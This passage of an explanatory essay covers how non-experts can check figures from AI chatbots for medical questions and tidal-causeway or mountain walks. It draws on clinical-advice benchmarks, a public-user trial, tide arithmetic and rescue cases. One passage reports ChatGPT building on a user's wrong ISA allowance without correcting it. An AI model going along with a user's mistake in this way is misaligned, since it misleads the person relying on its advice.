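| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 20.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24.6% |

The clinicians' tools did best, but Klaus and MacCarthy point out that these are not available to the general public. The leading general models of late 2026 are newer than those in the table and may do better.

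More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, often of counselling or follow-up. Wu and colleagues point out that an incomplete answer looks just like a complete one.

The percentages don't measure the risk to a parent who asks about a fever. The questions came from doctors and were about puzzling cases, and the automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the reply only implied it. Another test, *IatroBench* (2026), also found that omissions did more harm than wrong advice in all six models it tested, although its scoring was also done by an AI model.

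Wrong advice can be just as hard to recognise. One NOHARM case involved a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer who had reacted severely to an infusion of the drug nivolumab. The question was whether she could continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with preventive medicines, an infusion over 90 to 120 minutes, and checks of her vital signs every 15 minutes. Wu and colleagues present Gemini's answer as the weaker one. Its precise figures make it look careful, but a patient who confirmed each one would still not know that the mistake was going ahead with the infusion.

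### When members of the public use the models

A model may have the right knowledge and the user may still not benefit from it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, named the conditions that might be responsible, and chose one of five actions, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, most often the NHS's.

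| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using AI models, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

Much of what the models knew never made it into the participants' answers. The three models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because participants left out facts. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never gave the rest. Participants also failed to pick out the correct suggestions. Even when a model had mentioned a relevant condition, they left it out of their answers about half the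 time or more.

Small differences in wording could also greatly change the advice. Two participants described symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. One received advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care.

All three models are now long out of date. In a test by the company Cortico that included models from late 2026, the six best missed only 1.9% to 2.5% of serious cases but overrated the urgency of 27% to 29% of harmless ones. Cortico tested the models alone, so its results don't show whether members of the public would now do better with them. Newer models may ask better questions, which would reduce the first loss, but the user still has to act on the answer.

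The format of a test also affects its results. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT Health rated 51.6% of clear emergencies as less urgent than they were. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object that the study made the chatbot choose from four lettered answers and did not let it ask clarifying questions, which is not how people use the chatbot.

### The argument from missing knowledge

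These results support an argument that non-experts can't make some of the most important checks at all:

1. To judge whether a figure applies to a case, a person has to know which features of the case could change it.
2. A non-expert doesn't know which features those are.
3. A non-expert can therefore confirm that a figure matches the official one, but not that it is the right figure to use.

The same applies to omissions, since noticing one requires knowing what should be there. Tom Carrick, a mountain rescue volunteer, similarly notes in the BMC's *Mountain Rescue Awareness Day* that not everyone has the background to know what questions to ask.

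One reply is that checking an answer often takes less knowledge than producing it. Someone who couldn't design a bridge can still read its weight limit. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, some participants noticed a model's mistakes and steered the conversation away from them. One apparently held back information and later used it to test the model's suggestions. In another conversation, a model recommended calling Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number. A British user needs no medical training to see that this doesn't apply.

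But the same trial shows that this reply fails for diagnosis. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions participants put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than they would have by picking at random from the models' suggestions. Checking is easier than producing when the user can compare the answer with something they can see, count or look up, but choosing between two diagnoses takes much the same knowledge as making one.

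An institution can supply the expertise a user lacks by publishing decision-ready data, meaning information that already includes the expert's judgement. Northumberland County Council publishes safe crossing times for the causeway to Holy Island (Lindisfarne), so drivers don't have to work out from a tide table when it will flood. Similarly, a parent using a dose chart by weight can find the child's row and read off the millilitres without choosing a formula.

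Such data still apply only under certain conditions. A dose chart covers one strength of one medicine, and may not suit a child with kidney disease or one who has already had the same drug in a cold remedy. A good chart states these conditions in words a parent can understand, so the parent can check whether it applies by reading it. Crossing rules can also be too simple. The three-hour rule for Sully Island does not account for the height of the tide, and the women came back at about the three-hour limit.

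People also have to look at the data and act on them. Sully Island has traffic lights that show when it is safe to cross, but the RNLI describes an evening in May when two people ended up in the water. The Met Office's warning didn't keep the walkers off Cader Idris either, though neither Hughes nor Grice reports whether the walkers had seen it.

The argument therefore fails where a competent body has already made the judgement and the user's case meets the stated conditions. It still holds for a beach with no crossing times, a patient with two illnesses or a first winter walk, where the user has to get the missing knowledge from someone else.

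### Can an AI model's explanation fill the gap?

An AI model could supply some of that knowledge, such as that the height of the tide matters, or what a 60 mph wind does to a person on a ridge. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, models given the full scenario named a relevant condition nearly every time. *First, do NOHARM* found that general models performed best only when their instructions encouraged completeness. The walkers on Cader Idris also seem to have got useful help from AI once they were in trouble. Gareth Davies, one of the rescuers, told Grice that the walkers had asked an AI what to do when stuck on a mountain.

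A model's explanation of its answer can repeat the error that the explanation should help the user find. In an experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who relied on AI explanations missed more than half of the errors. A model may also build on the user's mistake. When the British consumer organisation Which? asked ChatGPT how to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance, ChatGPT gave advice without correcting the amount. The allowance, a limit on tax-free savings, was £20,000. A walker who asks what to pack for a summit in a storm may likewise get a good packing list but no advice to stay at home.

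Asking a second model to check the first helps only partly. In the NOHARM tests, having a model review another model's advice improved the overall score by 2.6 percentage points more than having it review its own, but which model did the final review mattered more. When 101 American physicians wrote treatment plans, some with the help of GPT-5.4, the doctors and the model each suggested appropriate actions that the other had missed. A user without expertise is much less able to catch such omissions.

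A chatbot's explanation is most useful for finding things to look up or ask about. If it includes the claim that the height of the tide doesn't matter at a causeway, the walker has no other evidence for this and should ask someone who knows the place.

### Getting help and knowing when to stop

The best person to ask is someone at the body that issued the figure, or someone qualified to interpret it, such as a pharmacist for a medicine. The RNLI (2025) tells people who don't understand the tide times to check local advice. Davies, the rescuer, also recommends local knowledge of mountains, and gives the example of an experienced walker who says a route "was a lot for me", which a beginner can understand more easily than a wind speed.

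It helps to describe the whole plan instead of asking for one number. The correct answer to "When is high tide on Wednesday?" is 8 pm, which would not have helped the two women. A better question would be, "We want to walk to Sully Island on Wednesday afternoon and start back just before five. Is that safe?" Someone who knows the causeway can then bring up the height of the tide, even though the walkers didn't know to ask about it.

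A parent checking a chatbot's dose for a child's medicine should tell the pharmacist the whole plan, including the child's age, weight and illnesses, the strength on the bottle, and every other medicine the child has had that day. The parent should not mention the chatbot's dose until the pharmacist has given one, so that the pharmacist's answer is an independent check.

People who don't know which facts matter will leave some out. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) points out that patients often describe their problems vaguely, play them down or misunderstand what is wrong, while tests of AI models mostly use cases that someone has already organized. A good adviser asks questions to fill the gaps. If a human adviser or a chatbot answers a complicated request without asking anything, the user can ask what else the adviser or chatbot needs to know.

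One way to tell when to stop checking a figure is to ask what value would change the plan. A walker who can't name a wind speed that would make them turn back doesn't know enough to use the forecast, however accurate it is. Similarly, a parent who doesn't know what temperature calls for a doctor can't use a child's reading. Confirming the number again wouldn't help either of them.

The safe way to stop depends on the plan. Calling off a walk does little harm, but leaving an illness untreated can be dangerous. In the NOHARM study, doing nothing carried more potential for severe harm than following the advice of any model tested. With a medical problem, stopping should therefore mean letting a clinician decide.

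In a 2026 poll cited by *CARE-Bench*, 32% of American adults said they had used chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, participants tended to underestimate how urgent the scenarios were, with or without an AI model. Someone hesitating between two levels of care should therefore choose the more urgent one, and should not spend time checking figures if the symptoms could be an emergency.

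Users may also need to abandon a plan they have already started. Anyone who finds the Sully causeway under water should stay on the island, as the RNLI told the two women to do, then call 999 and ask for the Coastguard.

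## How are the checks combined for a whole plan?

A plan for one day out can depend on twenty figures, and few people will check all twenty with equal care. These steps direct the effort to the figures that matter most:

1. List every figure and assumption in the plan, including any the AI model left out.
2. Rank each one by the harm it would do if wrong, and by whether the error would show in time to turn back.
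3. Choose a reference check, a recalculation or an expert for each important figure.
4. Set a safety margin for the errors that get past the checks.
5. Write down the conditions for abandoning the plan.
6. Recheck anything that can change before or during the plan.

The list of checks needs to start from something other than the model's reply, such as official advice. HM Coastguard's *Coastal safety* covers checking the weather and tides, carrying a charged phone, and making sure someone on shore knows when to expect the walkers back. The list should also include assumptions, such as "the tide table already includes summer time".

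ISMP suggests failure mode and effects analysis for ranking, a method in which people list how each step could go wrong and what would follow. Engineers commonly score each failure for severity, likelihood and how hard it is to notice. The last score can help rank two figures that are equally dangerous. For example, walkers will notice a wrong walking time on the way out, but they may not notice a wrong low-water time until the sea has covered the path back.

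The choice of check depends on where the figure comes from. For the child's syrup, the parent can look up the 20 mg per kilogram on the label, recalculate the 4.5 mL, and ask a pharmacist whether the dose suits a child with kidney disease. ISMP advises deciding first what a check should catch, and prefers a few well-placed checks to many hurried ones. If no second person is available, ISMP considers it useful to go over the working again after a few hours or days, although people find other people's errors more easily than their own.

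Changing the plan can be better than checking it. ISMP calls double-checks a poor substitute for changes that prevent errors, such as physical barriers. A family that picks a beach that is easy to leave at any tide has fewer figures to get right.

### How much effort a figure deserves

A simple rule is to check a figure when:

probability of error × loss if it is wrong > cost of checking

Suppose a chatbot has given a walker the closing time of a café and the time of the last bus, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. Checking either one takes two minutes, which costs 50p if the walker values time at £15 an hour. Finding the café closed would be a disappointment worth about £3, or 30p on average, so the walker can skip that check. Missing the last bus would mean a £40 taxi, or £4 on average, so the bus time is worth checking. This assumes that a check always finds the error. If it found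 only half of such errors, checking the bus time would be worth £2, still well above 50p.

The UK government's guidance on checking official analysis contains a similar rule without the arithmetic. A draft of The AQuA Book's chapter *Proportionality* treats risk as a combination of how likely an error is and how large its effect could be. The larger the possible effect, the more analysts should do to make errors unlikely. According to the draft, no amount of checking will remove all risk.

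The rule is hard to apply when the loss is death. Suppose the walker values staying alive at £2 million and guesses that a wrong time for low water would be fatal once in 1,000 cases. A wrong time then costs £2,000 on average, so a 50p check is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 1 in 4,000. But nobody knows whether the chance of an error in this particular time is 1 in 400, which would justify the check, or 1 in 40,000, which would not.

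The £2 million is no easier to defend, because money doesn't compensate someone who has died, and the person deciding may be risking someone else's life, as a parent does with a child's medicine. Treating the loss as infinite is worse, because any check would be worth any amount of time or money, even rechecking the same table for the fiftieth time. The rule would also no longer rank the figures that could kill someone if they were wrong.

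The decision seldom depends on the monetary value placed on a life. A two-minute look-up is worth doing for any figure that could be fatal if wrong. If the only good check takes a lot of work, such as surveying a causeway, the walker can give up the walk instead and lose little. When several figures could be fatal, the walker can choose the check that removes the most risk per minute. After one careful look at the official tide table, a second look removes very little risk, so the time is better spent on the wind forecast.

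### A worked example: a walk to a tidal island

The island, the causeway and their figures are invented. The example illustrates the method and is not for navigation.

Two adults want to spend a Saturday in July on an island that a causeway joins to the mainland around low tide. A chatbot gives low tide as 14:00 and the crossing time as 20 minutes. The walkers list what the plan depends on and check the important items.

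| Figure | Value after checking | How they check it | Would an error show in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of low water | 11:00 GMT, or 12:00 summer time | Official tide table | Perhaps not until the sea is over the causeway |
| Time of high water | 17:00 GMT, or 18:00 summer time | Same table | As above |
| Heights of low and high water | 1 m and 11 m | Same table, same day | As above |
| Level of the causeway | 7 m above Chart Datum | Harbour office | Partly, if they watch the causeway emerge |
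| Crossing time | 30 minutes | 1.5 km on the map at a slow 3 km/h | Yes, on the way out |
| Weather | Light wind, average pressure | Forecast the night before and that morning | Partly |
| Café closing time | 15:00 | No check | Yes, harmlessly |

The chatbot gave a time for low tide that was two hours too late. The official table doesn't list when the sea will cover the causeway, so the walkers have to calculate it.

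The rule of twelfths is a quick way to estimate how far the tide has risen. It divides the tidal range into twelve equal parts, where the range is the difference in height between low and high water. The sea rises by one part in the first hour after low water, two in the second, three in the third, three in the fourth, two in the fifth and one in the sixth, so half the rise comes in the two middle hours. The table applies the rule to this tide and to a smaller one, which rises from 4 to 8 metres.

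| Hours after low water | Total rise | Height, large tide | Height, small tide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 m | 4.0 m |
| 1 | 1/12 | 1.8 m | 4.3 m |
| 2 | 3/12 | 3.5 m | 5.0 m |
| 3 | 6/12 | 6.0 m | 6.0 m |
| 4 | 9/12 | 8.5 m | 7.0 m |
| 5 | 11/12 | 10.2 m | 7.7 m |
| 6 | 12/12 | 11.0 m | 8.0 m |

On the large tide, the sea is at 6 metres three hours after low water and rises 2.5 metres in the fourth hour. It rises the last metre to the causeway in 0.4 hours, so the causeway floods 3.4 hours after low water, at 15:24, which is 2.6 hours before high water. On the small tide, the sea reaches the causeway's height of 7 metres four hours after low water, two hours before high water. If low water were at noon on both days, the large tide would cover the causeway 36 minutes sooner, even though it starts three metres lower.

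Real crossing times vary even more. In Northumberland County Council's timetable for the road to Holy Island, one safe period on 24 March 2025 lasted 10 hours, while one on 31 March lasted only 5 hours 25 minutes. The new moon was on 29 March, and the largest tides usually come about two days after a new or full moon. A fixed rule such as "three hours either side of low water" cannot fit both days.

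### Where the rule of twelfths goes wrong

The rule approximates a smooth cosine curve, which gives 15:23 instead of 15:24. The assumption of six hours between low and high water matters more. The average is nearer 6 hours 12 minutes, and with that interval the curve has the water reaching the causeway 3 hours 30 minutes after low water. Counting 3.4 hours forward from low water therefore gives a time six minutes too early, which is safe, but counting 2.6 hours back from high water gives a time six minutes too late.

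The shape of the tide can cause larger errors. The rule of twelfths assumes a fairly symmetrical tide, according to the American Canoe Association's *Tides & Current Approximations* (2025). Shallow water distorts the curve, as ICSM's *The Factors Contributing to the level of Confidence in the Tidal* (2017), an Australian official paper, explains. Unlike the rule, official predictions can largely allow for this. The UK Hydrographic Office gives the examples of Southampton's double high waters and Portland's double low waters. A local crossing table is better than the rule wherever one exists.

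The walkers also have to measure the tide and the causeway from the same baseline. At Liverpool, Chart Datum is 4.93 metres below the Ordnance Datum used on land maps, according to NTSLF's *Differences at selected ports in the UK and Ireland*. Suppose the gap at the invented port is 5 metres. A reply that gave tide heights above Ordnance Datum would list high water as 6 metres. Anyone who compared this with the causeway's height of 7 metres above Chart Datum would wrongly conclude that the causeway never floods.

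### Which figures decide safety

Sensitivity is how much a decision changes when one figure changes. The decision here is when to leave the island. With no margin, the latest time to leave is 14:54, 30 minutes before the causeway floods. The table shows how many minutes each mistake would take off that time, and off the equivalent time for the small tide.

| What is different from the plan | Large tide | Small tide |
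|---|---|---|
| Low water is two hours earlier | 120 min | 120 min |
| Low water is one hour earlier, through a clock error | 60 min | 60 min |
| Low water is 15 minutes earlier | 15 min | 15 min |
| The causeway is 0.5 m lower | 12 min | 30 min |
| Low air pressure raises the sea by 0.3 m | 7 min | 18 min |
| Strong wind raises the sea by 1.26 m | 30 min | 76 min |
| The crossing takes 45 minutes | 15 min | 15 min |

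The wind figure comes from Caernarfon Harbour's *Effect of Weather on Tidal Predictions for Caernarfon*, which lists a change of 1.26 metres for the strongest wind in its table, if the wind has blown from the worst direction for at least 24 hours. The invented island could be more or less exposed than Caernarfon.

The time of low water matters most, because an error in it shifts the departure time by the same amount and can easily be an hour or two. An extra minute of walking has the same effect as a one-minute error in the tide time, but a 1.5 km crossing is unlikely to take two hours longer than planned. The baseline is the next most important. An error of half a metre in the causeway's level shifts the departure time by only 12 minutes on the large tide, but mixing up baselines can hide the danger entirely. If the walkers have time for only two careful checks, they should confirm the time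 of low water, including the clock it uses, and ask the harbour office for the causeway's level above Chart Datum.

Changing one figure at a time can hide the effect of several changing together. A storm may raise the sea and slow the walkers, so the margin has to cover several problems at once.

### Setting the margin

For the large tide, the walkers add up the minutes they allow for the smaller problems: 15 for the tide time, 12 for the level of the causeway, 7 for air pressure and 15 for slow walking. The total is 49 minutes, which they round up to an hour. They will leave the island at 13:54 and should be ashore by 14:24.

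On the small tide the same problems add up to 78 minutes, because the sea rises more slowly and each extra centimetre adds more time. Before rounding, the latest departure would be 14:12, compared with 14:05 on the large tide. The larger margin uses up most of the 36 extra minutes that the small tide seemed to allow.

The next table shows what would happen if the walkers used the same method with a wrong time for low water. The true time of low water is 12:00, and the causeway floods at 15:24.

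| Low water in the plan | They leave the island | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 (correct) | 13:54 | Ashore with 60 minutes to spare |
| 12:15 | 14:09 | Ashore with 45 minutes to spare |
| 13:00 (summer-time hour added twice) | 14:54 | Ashore just as the causeway floods |
| 14:00 (the chatbot's time) | 15:54 | About 1.25 m of water over the causeway when they set off |

A one-hour margin absorbs the 15-minute error, but a clock error uses all of it. The margin doesn't protect against the chatbot's two-hour error, which is about as large as the error in the ChatGPT tide time at Sully Island. Only a check or a much larger margin can protect against an error of that size.

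Northumberland County Council's advice for the walking route over the sands to Holy Island includes such a margin. The council advises walkers never to cross on a rising tide and to aim to finish before the midpoint of the road's safe period. It also advises them to go in daylight with someone who has local knowledge. On the invented causeway, the midpoint is low water, so the walkers would have to be ashore by 12:00. If they relied on the chatbot's low tide of 14:00, they would still be ashore 84 minutes before the causeway flooded. The visit would be shorter, but the return would no longer depend on the height of the tide or the level of the causeway, so the council's rule is a good choice for anyone who can't confirm those figures.

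### Conditions for stopping, and what to recheck

The walkers write down their conditions before setting out, while changing the plan is still easy:

- They will cancel if the forecast includes a storm surge or strong onshore wind, because the margin doesn't cover either.
- They will turn back if the outward crossing takes more than 45 minutes.
- They will leave the island when an alarm rings at 13:54, even if lunch has only just arrived.
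- If water is already over the causeway, they will stay on the island and call the Coastguard.

They also tell a friend that they will be ashore by 14:24, and ask the friend to call the Coastguard if they haven't phoned by 15:00. This brings help sooner if one of the figures is wrong.

On the morning of the walk, the walkers check the forecast again. If they move the trip to Sunday, they have to look up both the times and the heights again. A draft of The AQuA Book's chapter *Analysis* has government analysts keep a record of their checks, assumptions and changes, and return to an earlier stage if a change requires it. A note on a phone is enough of a record for the walkers.

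Walkers can also check the plan by watching the causeway. If the tide falls in the same way as it rises, the causeway should emerge 3.4 hours before low water, at 08:36. Seeing it emerge at about that time tests the low-water time, the heights and the causeway level together. This check would also have exposed the chatbot's error, because with low tide at 14:00 the causeway should still have been under water at 10:00, and the walkers would have found it dry. A causeway that is dry earlier than expected may mean that the tide will also return earlier than expected.

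### Official guidance on planning with AI

At the end of August 2026, three novice hikers needed rescuing from Mount Shasta in California after relying heavily on Google's Gemini. In response, the Siskiyou County Sheriff's Office advised hikers to call the local ranger station before a trip and "never rely solely on AI for your trip planning", ABC News reports in *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026). The office also told hikers to check often that they are on the right route, and not to depend only on phones or GPS.

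According to the sheriff's office, Gemini had advised the hikers to bring far less food and water than they needed. They left camp at 3 am for an eight-hour climb to the summit, which would have put them there at 11 am, an hour before the recommended turnaround time. But they reached the summit at 7 pm, after 16 hours, and came down in the dark. One hurt his knee, and they got lost and spent the night in a steep canyon.

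No reasonable margin would cover a climb that takes twice as long as planned, but turning around at noon would have kept the hikers out of most of this trouble. A turnaround time works whichever figure is wrong, because hikers who aren't at the top by noon turn back whether they misjudged the distance, their fitness or the route. Neither ABC News nor *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry* (Peterson, 2026) reports whether the hikers knew about the noon limit.

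Calling the rangers is a form of expert check and may also catch omissions. Consulting more sources is not enough on its own. Peterson describes how a helicopter crew rescued a 16-year-old from a ledge in British Columbia. The teenager had used Claude to help plan the trip, but said he had also consulted Google Maps and the hiking app AllTrails.

It is too early to tell whether AI planning is causing more rescues. The superintendent of Grand Teton National Park told Peterson that the share of visitors who reported using AI for travel information rose from zero to 26% in about a year. But Mount Shasta was heading for an average year, with about a dozen rescues. Wyoming had recorded 312 search and rescue calls by late October 2026, compared with full-year totals of 466 in 2025 and 377 in 2024. The 2026 count covers only part of the year, though Peterson compares it with the full-year totals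 and describes a fall. At the same pace, 2026 would end with about 385 calls, slightly more than in 2024.

### Which steps rest on evidence

Tide predictions have strong support because the UK Hydrographic Office compares them with the tides that gauges record, as its *Tidal Harmonic Analysis and Prediction* describes. The reference check on low water therefore uses a figure from a publisher that measures the errors in its predictions.

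Many people would struggle with the calculation. In the Bangor University survey, reported in full in *Cut Off by the Tide* (Morris-Webb, Austin and colleagues, 2025), 74.4% found at least one correct time for low water when given a tide table. The university's figure of 24% able to interpret a table comes from a harder question, about the latest time to leave an island that the incoming tide cuts off at mid-tide. Even that question was easier than the worked example, because mid-tide comes about three hours after low water whatever the heights are. Most people should therefore use the rule of twelfths only to check whether a published crossing time or local advice is plausible.

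The evidence for second checks is mixed and comes mainly from hospitals. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) cites tests of individual checks, but its advice to use a few well-placed checks is a judgement based partly on studies in which staff had no time to check properly.

Margins and stopping conditions also rest mostly on judgement. Northumberland County Council tells drivers to allow an extra 30 minutes for wind and other local conditions, but its page gives no calculation for this figure. The noon turnaround on Mount Shasta is meant to leave enough daylight for the descent, but the sheriff's office cites no data on how many accidents it prevents. None of these sources reports a trial in which people planned with AI and followed the whole procedure.

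People don't always keep to a well-publicised limit. In August 2025 Northumberland County Council reported that the sea had stranded several cars on the Holy Island causeway that year, despite warning signs, digital displays and published safe times. Some people may lose track of time. Of the 207 people in the Bangor survey whom the tide had cut off or nearly cut off, 10% mentioned being distracted and 5% mentioned getting the tide times wrong. Both figures are probably too low, because people described what happened in their own words and may have left out the cause. Still, they suggest that an alarm set for 13:54 could matter as much as checking the tide table again.
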